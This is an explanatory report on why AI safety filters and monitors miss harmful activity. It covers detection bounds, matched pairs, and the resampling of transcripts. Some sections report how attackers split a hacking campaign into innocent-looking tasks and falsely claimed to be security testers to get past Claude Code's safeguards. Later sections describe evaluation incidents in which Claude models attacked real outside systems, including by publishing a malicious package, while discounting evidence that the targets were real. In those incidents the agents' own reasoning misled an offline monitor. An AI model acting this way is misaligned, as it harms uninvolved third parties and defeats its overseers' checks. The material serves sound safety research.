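Attackers used this approach before researchers built a test for it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

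Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because of what it calls the "sustained nature of the attack." Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as they identified them. Brown and colleagues describe this work as stitching together evidence from separate sessions.

Several layers from the table above would have mattered here. At its peak, the group's software made thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. A judge can detect this from the account's records but not from a single request. The operators' cover story depended on whether the targets had hired anyone to test their defences, which a judge could only guess from the conversation.

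The case doesn't show how much the wider view contributed, because the judge changed as well. Human investigators, with extensive help from Claude, replaced the automated checks. Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and developed new ways to investigate large distributed operations. It could separate the effect of the wider view from that of a better judge by running the old classifiers on the linked sessions and the new ones on single sessions.

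### Hateful stories in harmless pictures

Harm can also be spread over several images. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adapted 55 hateful stories into sequences of two to five pictures, each ordinary by itself. Five commercial image generators completed all but 2.2% to 6.2% of the sequences they attempted. The researchers also wrote an innocent version of each story. In one pair, the forest and the children stay the same, but a hostile hunter becomes a friendly park ranger.

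They used one model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, to detect the hateful stories from different inputs.

| What the judge received | How it judged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the finished pictures | Directly | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| All the finished pictures | Described them first | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| The first picture and the user's prompts | After each new prompt | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| The user's prompts only | After each new prompt | 97.3% | 1.82% |

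The 67.5% and 97.3% figures cannot safely be compared, because the prompt-only test used 110 hateful stories and the other tests used 969 sets of pictures. The 92.6% figure is a better comparison because it comes from the same 969 sets. The prompts state in words what the pictures convey through small lettering or a change between panels, so they probably made the evidence easier to find. However, the prompts replaced the later pictures rather than adding to them, and the judge had several chances to catch each story. A stricter test would add the prompts to the full set of pictures and ask for one verdict.

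Describing the pictures before judging the story raised recall by 9 points without adding any information, so at least some of the original misses were scoring failures. The dedicated safety models did much worse. Llama Guard 4 received all the pictures and caught 1.4% of the hateful stories. LlavaGuard received them joined into a single image and caught none.

Leng and colleagues attribute such failures to detectors that mostly assess each image separately. Developers may have built them that way, but in these tests the detectors received the whole story. Two people who independently labeled the generated picture sets agreed 95.2% of the time, so the pictures usually contained enough evidence for a person to judge them. Most of these misses were therefore probably scoring failures, even though the harm was spread over several pictures.

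### Sorting errors by reading the input

Question-answering researchers had already worked on a similar diagnosis. Many systems look up documents before they answer, and a wrong answer may mean that the documents lacked the information or that the model misused them. In *Sufficient Context*, a study with Google, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the documents sufficient context if they support a plausible answer to the question. A rater can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, which made it practical to sort errors automatically.

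Models were still right in 35% to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient. For example, they guessed correctly on yes-or-no questions or had learned the answer in training. A safety judge can be right for the same reasons, so one correct flag doesn't prove that its input contained enough evidence.

Extra documents also made models less likely to decline to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of the questions when it had no documents, but only 18.6% when it had some. A judge with a long account history may similarly stop using its "can't tell" option, even if the history is irrelevant.

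An AI team could use a rater like this for a quick first sort, but the definition of "sufficient" needs changing. "Innocent" is a plausible verdict on the web-form question, so Joren and colleagues would presumably count the filter's view as sufficient. A safety component's view has to contain enough information to tell the harmful item from innocent ones that look like it. A rater can't establish that from one item, so the team still needs experiments with innocent cases.

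### Changing the judge and the view together

Suppose the chatbot company collects 200 confirmed misses and runs each through every combination of two judges and two views. It resets the threshold for each combination to flag 1% of innocent items. The results in the table are invented.

| | Original view | Wider view |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 6% (12 misses caught) | 48% (96) |
| Stronger judge | 15% (30) | 81% (162) |

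The plain rerun catches 6% because the judge's scores vary from one run to the next, so improvements are measured from that 6%. The stronger judge alone adds 15 − 6 = 9 points, and the wider view alone adds 48 − 6 = 42. If the two changes worked independently, together they would add 51 points. They add 81 − 6 = 75, and the extra 24 points are the interaction between them.

The credit for the interaction depends on which change the company makes first. If it upgrades the judge first, the upgrade adds 9 points and the wider view then adds 66. If it widens the view first, the wider view adds 42 points and the upgrade then adds 33. Averaging over the two orders, which gives what economists call a Shapley value, credits the upgrade with (9 + 33) / 2 = 21 points and the wider view with (42 + 66) / 2 = 54, for a total of 75. This is a fair way to split the credit, but it doesn't predict what either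 change would do alone.

With only 200 misses, chance can shift the results by several points. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 48%, that is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The 95% range extends about twice the standard error in each direction, which here is about 7 points. The squared standard error of a difference between two runs is the sum of their squared standard errors.

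| Quantity | Estimate (points) | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge alone | 9 | 3 to 15 |
| Wider view alone | 42 | 34 to 50 |
| Interaction | 24 | 13 to 35 |
| Judge, averaged over both orders | 21 | 16 to 26 |
| View, averaged over both orders | 54 | 49 to 59 |

These ranges treat the four runs as separate samples, although all four used the same misses. A better method is to draw 200 misses at random from the collection, allowing repeats, keep each miss's four results together, and repeat the calculation a few thousand times. If many of the misses came from the same attackers, the team should instead draw attackers at random and include all of each one's misses, which will usually make the ranges wider.

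The threshold is uncertain too. If the company sets it to flag 10 of 1,000 innocent items, the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the company instead sets it to flag 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

The company can learn more by looking at which misses each run caught. The following breakdown is one of several that fit the totals, assuming the combined run catches everything the other runs catch.

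| What it took to catch the miss | Misses | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A plain rerun | 12 | Random variation in the judge |
| The stronger judge, but not the wider view alone | 8 | Scoring failure |
| Either change | 10 | Scoring failure |
| The wider view, but not the stronger judge alone | 74 | Probable blind spot |
| Both changes together | 58 | Probable blind spot, and the original judge can't use the missing evidence |
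| Nothing tested | 38 | Unknown |

The interaction is the number of misses that need both changes minus the number that either change alone would fix. Here that is 58 − 10 = 48 misses, or 24% of the 200. An interaction of zero wouldn't prove that no miss needs both changes, because the two groups could be the same size.

A company that tested only the stronger judge would see a 9-point improvement and might give up on better judges. But with the wider view, the same judge adds 33 points. Testing only the wider view would also mislead the company, since 48% might look like the most that extra information can achieve.

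Some of the remaining 38 misses (19%) may be innocent items that a reviewer labeled as harmful. Others may need an even better judge, or information the company didn't include, such as records held by a bank or another AI company. In some cases, the evidence may not have existed when the filter had to decide. In others, the harm may look so much like innocent activity that no judge could catch it at a 1% false-positive rate, even with the wider view. Rechecking the labels first makes sense, because reading 38 cases takes a day or two and wrong labels would waste the effort spent on everything else.

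## Calculating what no judge could detect from the same input

When every judge on a panel calls a missed item innocent, a calculation can sometimes show that even a better judge couldn't catch it from the same input. The calculation uses only that input and how often innocent people produce it, so the result holds for every possible judge.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is a harmful case and an innocent case that give a component exactly the same input, like the two uses of the web-form question. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that every judge must treat the two cases alike, because a judge computes its verdict only from its input.

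Suppose 1,000 people ask that question in the same words, and 5 of them are building phishing kits. The filter flags each person with the same probability, *r*, so on average it flags 5*r* malicious users and 995*r* innocent ones.

| Chance of a flag (*r*) | Malicious users caught | Innocent users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 9.95 |
| 20% | 1 | 199 |
| 100% | 5 | 995 |

Each malicious user caught costs 199 false alarms, whatever the value of *r*.

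The company might still flag the question every time. If the month's traffic contains a million innocent messages, doing so raises the false-positive rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so the company could flag about ten such questions before reaching a 1% limit. A matched pair proves that no judge can separate the two cases, but the company also has to know how common the innocent version is before it can call the miss a blind spot.

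### Views that partly overlap

Harmful and innocent messages may overlap a lot, even though most harmful messages aren't exact copies of innocent ones. Suppose the company sorts requests about web forms into four kinds, and the text contains no other clue. The shares are invented.

| What the user asks for | Share of harmful requests | Share of innocent requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A form that hides where it sends the data | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |
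| A form that matches a bank's page | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| A form that emails its contents | 35% | 27.5% | 1.3 |
| Anything else about web forms | 50% | 70% | 0.7 |

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, shows that the best possible detector flags the views with the highest ratio first and works down the list until it reaches its false-positive limit. Any other detector would use some of its false positives on views where each one catches fewer harmful requests. With a limit of 1%, the best detector flags every request of the first kind, which uses half the limit, and a quarter of the second kind, which uses the rest. Its recall is 5% + 2.5%, or 7.5%.

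The total variation distance measures how far apart the two groups are. To find it, we look for the set of views with the largest difference between the percentage of all harmful requests it contains and the percentage of all innocent ones. In the table, that set is the first three rows, which contain 50% of the harmful requests and 30% of the innocent ones, so the distance is 0.2. A distance of 0 means the two groups look identical, and 1 means they never overlap.

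The distance limits every detector:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

The proof starts from the set of views that a detector flags. The detector's recall is the share of harmful items whose views fall in that set, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent items whose views do. Recall minus the false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the largest difference that any set produces. A detector with some randomness is a mixture of such sets, so the limit also applies to it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) states the same bound for checks that watch running programs.

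With a distance of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 21%. The best detector for the table reaches only 7.5%, because its recall exceeds its false-positive rate by 20 points only when it flags 30% of innocent requests. The bound can therefore prove that a view is too narrow, but not that it is good enough. A team that knows the shares should calculate the best recall at its own false-positive limit, as above, instead of relying on the distance.

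The limit is stricter if a company wants to protect every innocent person, not just the average one. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) considers a university that screens essays for AI writing and caps each student's false-positive rate at 1%. If the student who writes most like the AI has a distance of 0.05 from the AI, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. The chatbot company has a similar problem with professional security testers, whose requests closely resemble those of attackers.

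The ceiling on detection can be low for one message but higher for a whole account. According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), if one item gives a distance of *d*, then *n* independent items from the same source give a distance of at least 1 − 2e^(−*nd*²/2). With *d* = 0.2 and 100 messages, this minimum is about 0.73. Attackers can slow the growth in distance by mixing innocent messages with harmful ones.

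### Comparing a judge with the ceiling

Once we know the ceiling, we can separate the misses that no judge could avoid from those that a better judge could. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) did this with tests in which the distance was known exactly. In each test, an assistant looks up a personal detail for a customer and sometimes returns another customer's detail by mistake. A monitor reads the exchange and decides whether the assistant leaked someone else's data.

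At a distance of 0, the leaked value is as plausible as the right one. At a distance of 1, it is the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. Xu scored monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of innocent items allowed. The highest possible balanced accuracy is ½ + ½*d*, which restates the bound above.

Nine language models scored about 50% at a distance of 0, the best any monitor can do there. At a distance of 1, the models averaged 60.9% while a 20-line program scored 100%, so the 39-point gap was a scoring failure. In a separate comparison, telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, but it made no difference at a distance of 0.

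The most capable models Xu tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now far behind the best. Current models may close much of the gap at a distance of 1, but they can't score above 50% at a distance of 0.

The ceiling on detection depends on what the judge examines, even if the system records much more. Cao, Deng and Kersting had AI agents write programs for tasks such as arcade games, along with checks meant to detect when a program's assumptions no longer held. The researchers then changed the rules of the tasks. In the game Seaquest, the checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52% of the resulting failures. A general monitor trained to recognize normal records missed only 5%, but it also raised an alarm in 69% of the cases where the program still worked after the change.

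Cao and colleagues then kept the programs fixed and made their checks examine more relations between recorded variables. The checks missed 51% of failures with one added relation, chosen at random, and under 4% with 32. The records already contained the evidence, but the checks had examined too few relations to detect it.

### A limit on what extra information can add

A company that is thinking of widening a judge's view would like to know in advance how much the extra information could help. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a limit on this. Let X be what the monitor already receives, Z the added information, and Y the correct answer. Then:

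gain in the best monitor's accuracy ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

The conditional mutual information, I(Y; Z | X), measures how much learning Z reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. In the paper, X is a user's prompt and Z is the model's reasoning, but the proof works for any added input.

The proof starts with a single case, where the expected gain in accuracy is at most the total change in the predicted probabilities when Z becomes known. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, this change is at most the square root of twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two predictions differ. The average of that divergence over all cases is the conditional mutual information.

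If the mutual information is zero, the added input can't help any monitor, and the company can save itself the trouble of collecting it. For larger values, the bound can be very loose. Take the 1,000 people who send the same question, and suppose an account record reveals exactly which 5 are malicious. Everyone's text is the same, so the mutual information equals the whole uncertainty about who is malicious:

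−0.005 ln 0.005 − 0.995 ln 0.995 ≈ 0.0315

The bound is √(2 × 0.0315), or about 0.25, so it allows a gain of up to 25 percentage points. The true gain is 0.5 percentage points, because the most accurate monitor without the record labels everyone innocent and is already right 99.5% of the time. Adding the record raises that to 100%.

The gain in accuracy looks negligible, although recall rose from 0% to 100% with no false alarms. A useful input can even fail to raise accuracy at all. Suppose the record only narrows the 1,000 people to 12, including all 5 malicious ones. Flagging the 12 catches every malicious user at a false-positive rate of 7/995, or 0.7%, which is within the company's limit. But it gives 7 wrong answers, while flagging nobody gives only 5, so the most accurate monitor ignores the record.

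Anwar and colleagues use "information gap" to mean the error a monitor makes when it misinterprets reasoning it can already see, for example because the agent reasons in a private code. They call the other source of error "elicitation error", where the monitor misjudges whether an output has the property it is looking for. Neither involves missing input, so both are scoring failures in the sense used here. An engineer could easily misread "information gap" as a reason to collect more data, which would be the wrong repair.

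### Faults that no observer can confirm

In 1995, Sampath and colleagues studied a version of this problem, called diagnosability, in systems that move from one event to the next, such as industrial machines. A fault is diagnosable if an observer who sees only some of the events can always eventually become certain that it has happened.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives several small examples, which we can picture as machines with a status light. The fault itself is invisible.

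| What the light does after a fault | Can an observer confirm the fault? |
|---|---|
| Turns red two steps later | Yes |
| Stays green forever, as it does without a fault | No |
| Turns red eventually, after any length of time | Yes, but with no deadline |

The last machine counts as diagnosable, but that is little use to a safety component that has to stop a harm before it happens.

To test a design, an engineer searches a model of the system, rather than its logs, for a matched pair, meaning a faulty run and a fault-free run that look the same to the observer forever. If such a pair exists, the observer can't always confirm the fault. Nobody can write a complete model of what a chatbot's users might type, but a team can model which messages and records reach each check, then search that model for harms that no check could confirm.

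Several observers can all miss a fault even if they have enough evidence between them to detect it. *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (2010) proves that separate observers miss a fault when each cannot tell the faulty run from some fault-free run, which can be a different run for each observer. For example, suppose one check detects only that a user copied a bank's login page, which web developers do, and another detects only that the user wrote to the bank's customers, which marketing staff do. Each action has an innocent explanation, but few innocent users would do both. Combining the two checks could reveal the harm, while adding a third that detects only copied login pages would not. Mahran similarly proves that adding an AI monitor to a group makes the group's combined view more precise only if that monitor can distinguish two inputs that none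 of the others can.

### Rules that apply to several runs

Some rules concern how a system's runs relate to each other, so reading each run separately isn't enough to enforce them. Clarkson and Schneider named these rules and worked out their theory in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An engineer can check "never write to the network after reading a file" one run at a time, but not "the average response time over all runs is under a second", because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. Noninterference, a rule from computer security, can't be checked one run at a time either. It requires that the commands of users with access to secrets not affect what other users see, and one run can't show what those other users would have seen without the commands.

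Their example of a divided secret resembles the phishing kit case. Suppose a company splits a secret into three parts, and each run of a program can reveal one part. A check that reads one run at a time and allows all three parts will let the whole secret out over three runs. It can prevent this by always blocking one of the parts, but then it also blocks people who only wanted that part. The chatbot company could likewise refuse every request to copy a bank's login page. That would stop phishing kits that need the chatbot to make the copy, but it would also turn away the bank's own developers.

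Clarkson and Schneider also count ordinary single-run rules as hyperproperties, but the limit applies only to policies that have no equivalent rule about each run.

The remedy is to give the check several runs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if *k* runs are always enough to reveal a violation, an engineer can turn the policy into an ordinary rule about *k* runs side by side. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) studies ways to enforce such policies while a system is running, whether the runs arrive together or one after another. The monitor that catches more attacks by grouping conversations from different accounts is a rough practical version of this idea.

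A judge can't make up for a missing run by imagining it. Determining whether an assistant's answer depends on another customer's data requires comparing two runs, one with that data and one with different data. Xu told models to imagine the second run and compare it with the first. They scored 50.4%, and their imagined answer matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. When the models received a real second run and a rule for comparing the two, they scored 90.0%.

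These results are about certainty, which a filter doesn't need. A fault can't be confirmed if even one innocent run looks like the harmful one, however rare the innocent run is. But if that run happens only once a year, a filter can flag everything that looks like it and cause almost no false alarms. Xu makes the same point about leaks, where the total variation distance may be well above zero even when no single exchange can prove a leak.

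### The same prompt with safe and harmful answers

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models and used another model to label each answer as harmful or safe. The results contain thousands of natural matched pairs. In their example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model refuses, and another starts listing the steps. A filter that reads only the prompt receives the same input in both cases.

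The prompt labels matched the answer labels for only 50.46% of 41,944 pairs, barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.06). Most of the disagreement came from malicious prompts that got safe answers, because about half of the prompts were labeled "malicious" while only 3.7% of the answers were harmful. The low agreement therefore doesn't show that prompts contain almost no evidence about whether the answer will be harmful.

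The published counts allow a better estimate of the ceiling. Only 509 prompts got a harmful answer from any of the seven models, for a total of 1,535 harmful answers. A judge that knew exactly which prompts these were, but not which model would reply, would have to flag all 509 × 7 = 3,563 prompt-model pairs to catch every harmful answer. About 2,028 of those pairs are safe, which is about 5% of all safe pairs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the judge's recall would be between about 43% and 72%. The exact figure depends on how many models failed on each prompt, which the published counts give only in part.

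This ceiling is generous, because no real filter has advance information about which prompts will lead to harmful answers. It also assumes one filter serves all seven models. Only 18 prompts made every model give a harmful answer, and 159 made exactly one do so. A company that runs a single model could train its filter on that model's own failures and might beat the shared ceiling.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on prompts alone, but they had trained them on prompts and answers together, so those scores aren't a ceiling on what a classifier could detect from prompts. Without the answers, Llama Guard fell from 0.885 to 0.052 on a scale that combines precision and recall, where random guessing scores about 0.036. The other four classifiers still scored between 0.38 and 0.51, so the prompts did contain evidence, and Llama Guard's drop must reflect how much it had come to rely on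 answers.

### Estimating the limit from samples

In practice, a company doesn't know the true shares of harmful and innocent views, so it has to estimate them from samples. The team can show fairly easily that two groups differ by training a classifier and testing it on new items. If the classifier flags 30% of the harmful items and 10% of the innocent ones, the distance is at least about 0.2, allowing for sampling error. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) describes how to turn a classifier's results into a minimum distance with a stated level of confidence.

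To prove a blind spot, the team needs a maximum, which is much harder to find. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) proves that for continuous measurements, samples can't give a useful maximum without further assumptions. If no two items in the samples are identical, an unnoticed feature might perfectly separate the harmful items from the rest. Long messages cause nearly the same difficulty, because people rarely write the same one twice.

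Sorting messages into groups, as in the table of web-form requests, makes the overlap easy to count. But it discards differences in wording, so the resulting limit applies to a judge that sees only the groups. A judge that reads the full text might do better.

Exact duplicates give a firmer answer, and they are common among short questions, standard commands and single tool calls. Suppose 60 of 100 harmful items match texts that make up 4% of innocent traffic, and each text has the same ratio of harmful to innocent use. With a 1% limit on false positives, the company can flag at most a quarter of the traffic matching those texts, which catches 15 of the 60 harmful items. Even if it caught the other 40 with no false alarms, recall would be at most 55%. This limit doesn't depend on any assumption about the other 40, though the counts have sampling error.

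### Near-matches

Two cases can look like a matched pair to a person and still differ in a way that a judge can use. Xu reports that an earlier version of the leak tests had this flaw. It used hand-written examples in which the leaked value was supposed to be indistinguishable from the right one, and two leading AI models approved all 40 scenarios. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that Xu could compare, the leaked value was larger or later than the right one. If the direction were random, a split that lopsided would happen about 3 times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by treating high numbers and late dates as suspicious. Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

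Xu fixed this by drawing two values from the same pool and tossing a coin to decide which one belonged to the customer. This guarantees that the shown value contains no clue, so nobody has to judge whether it looks plausible.

An engineer who collects pairs from real traffic can't toss a coin, but can compare exactly what the judge received, including timestamps, file names and spacing. Training a simple classifier on some of the pairs and testing it on the rest also helps. If it reliably beats chance, the pairs aren't matched. The bounds in *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018) imply that the number of examples needed depends on the kind of difference. A word that appears in 2% of harmful messages and no innocent ones should turn up within roughly 50 harmful messages. If a word appears in 50% of innocent messages and 52% of harmful ones, the engineer needs thousands of messages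 to be confident of the difference.

If attackers learn that the filter reacts to some habit of theirs, they can copy an innocent user's message exactly, and the distance for that message falls to zero. A ceiling calculated from past attacks is therefore too optimistic about attackers who adapt. Facts from outside the message, such as a bank's confirmation that it hired a particular developer, are harder to fake, so an identity check can sometimes help when a better reading of the text can't.

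## When the evidence was visible and was discounted

During hacking exercises in 2026, three Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organizations, because a configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, and how Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target.

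Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so in July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the model and its tools.) Six weeks later it withdrew much of that diagnosis. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted considerable evidence that the internet was real.

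An agent that must decide whether an attack is still part of an exercise acts as a check on itself. The model is the judge, and its view is the transcript so far, including its instructions, earlier reasoning and tool results. The July diagnosis attributed the failure to the view, which contained a false statement from Anthropic, while the September diagnosis attributed more of it to the judge.

### What the first diagnosis relied on

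In July the investigators mostly took the models' chain of thought at face value, and the models regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models wrote.

The July account also cited the third model as a reason for some hope that newer models might behave better. This unreleased research model had attacked a stranger's server after its own target shut down, then recognized that it had reached a real company and stopped without prompting. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its choices are correlated, it might have continued indefinitely.

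The July search was incomplete too. While gathering transcripts for an outside review in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

### Editing a transcript and running it again

Much of the September analysis uses resampling. An investigator cuts the saved transcript just before a decision, changes something the model had read or written, and lets the model continue from there many times. The investigator also reruns the unedited transcript, because a model can act differently each time. If the model attacks in 70% of unedited reruns and 20% of edited ones, the edit probably caused the drop, since the rest of the transcript was the same.

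To follow a model through several actions without affecting real systems, Anthropic had another Claude model simulate the tools' replies in the reruns. A separate model then graded what happened.

Unlike the wider-view test, resampling can also strengthen, weaken or move evidence already in the transcript. This lets an investigator check separately whether the model detected the evidence and whether detection changed what the model did.

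### Mythos 5 noticed the evidence and carried on

Anthropic showed each unedited tool output from the Mythos 5 run, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to be real. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly labeled new evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. It described the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored whether it was real.

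The gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the effect, because the copies were answering a direct question, while the 1% counts the model's unprompted remarks. The 72% is more useful. If the 79% and the 72% cover the same outputs, at least 51% of those outputs (79 + 72 − 100) looked real alone and simulated in context.

The copies may also have labeled outputs "real" too readily. A good simulation produces realistic outputs, and a judge that sees one output at a time might label those "real" too. Mixing in outputs from a convincing simulation would show how often that happens.

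Anthropic got stronger evidence by adding signs of a real internet, such as details of genuine security certificates, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one rerun it wrote that the site looked like either the real PyPI or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

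This looks like two scoring failures. Mythos 5 ranked the evidence wrongly, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and it needed far too much certainty before it would stop, which Anthropic calls recklessness. In one exchange, Mythos 5 gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the figure to 1% or 2% when the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway. Across many such exchanges, it moved to complete certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. A 5% chance of attacking strangers ought to be enough to stop, so better evidence that the target was real would not have fixed the second failure.

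A blunt statement did work. When Anthropic added one line to a tool's output saying the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic also tried a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The message's effect depended on where it appeared in the transcript.

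| Turns between the reminder and the decision | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction. Distance from the instruction might also matter by itself, and an engineer could test this by putting the same amount of neutral text in between. The situation in the later rows would also be uncommon in practice if 90% of runs stop at once, because Mythos 5 had apparently already carried on despite the reminder.

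### Other models given the same transcript

Anthropic also gave other models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the PyPI decision, which amounts to a stronger-judge test. Mythos 5 declined to take the next step in about 23% of reruns. Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85%, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined every time. Most older models declined more than half the time, so greater capability doesn't explain the difference.

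These results support the diagnosis of a scoring failure, because the other judges had the same input. A false-positive rate would make the evidence more convincing, since a model that abandoned every difficult exercise would score 100% here and be useless for testing. The comparison also covers only one action, and the other models were continuing a plan they hadn't made.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

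When asked during the attack whether its target was a real company, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorized to be there, reasoning that the exercise network could reach the company's site and the name matched.

Anthropic therefore edited two kinds of evidence separately. A domain registration record showing that the business was several years old made the company look more real, while a banner on the company's system and a note from the operator made clear that access was forbidden.

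| Edit to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record established something Opus 4.7 already accepted, and the useful information was about permission. An engineer who had tested only the record might have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.7 ignored evidence as persistently as Mythos 5 did.

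The exercise's instructions hadn't said which systems were in scope, so this looks partly like a blind spot. But Opus 4.7 could have done more with the information it had. Its reasoning questioned who owned the site, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had authorized the attack and whether that covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that nobody had. The question was leading, because Anthropic went on to ask what the model should do if it couldn't name a specific grant of permission. The concessions show that Opus 4.7 could draw the right conclusion when given a strong hint, but not that it knew all along.

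### A monitor persuaded by the agent's reasoning

Anthropic then replayed the three incidents through its monitors. The cyber classifiers stop customers from using Claude to hack. Auto mode checks each action that Claude's coding agent proposes. The offline monitor, a prompted copy of Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter, checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour.

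| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor with the agent's reasoning, actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Enough to catch the incident |
| Offline monitor without the reasoning, actions flagged | About 50% | Not reported | None |

The classifiers' success is weak evidence that they could distinguish a real attack from an exercise. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking task, and Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests because they flag so much. Auto mode may have failed on the research model because it had instructions to leave intended exercise activity alone, and that attack looked unusually like an ordinary exercise.

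Anthropic's new live monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment, reliably caught all these behaviours. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, so this result has the same weakness as OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face breach.

When the offline monitor had access to Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated and classified the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the same monitor flagged about half the actions. Anthropic's July investigators had made much the same mistake as the monitor.

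Adding information made the judge worse. This can't happen to an ideal judge, which can ignore anything that doesn't help. When a real judge catches less at the same false-positive rate after being given a wider view, the lost catches are scoring failures, because the narrower view already held enough evidence to make them. Irrelevant Wikipedia passages that She and colleagues attached to harmful requests also changed classifiers' verdicts. In this case, however, the added text was relevant and came from the agent that the monitor was supposed to check.

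As with OpenAI's replays, the false-positive rate is missing. The jump from 1% to 50% shows that the reasoning suppressed flags, but without the reasoning the monitor might also flag half the actions in a legitimate hacking exercise.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake. The offline monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it, and nothing in the tool calls or results raised a flag. Guan and colleagues likewise found an agent's reasoning far more useful to a monitor than its actions. But a team that tests a monitor with access to the reasoning only on candid agents will overestimate how much the reasoning helps. The team also needs test cases in which the agent's account of its own behaviour is wrong.

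### A second laboratory's experiments

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source project during tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used a similar method. Long runs often replace older text with a summary, so the researchers edited the summary Mythos 5 would continue from, adding up to 16 clarifications that the project's maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise.

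After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack, or prepared further harmful actions, in all 25 reruns with 16 clarifications. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 reruns.

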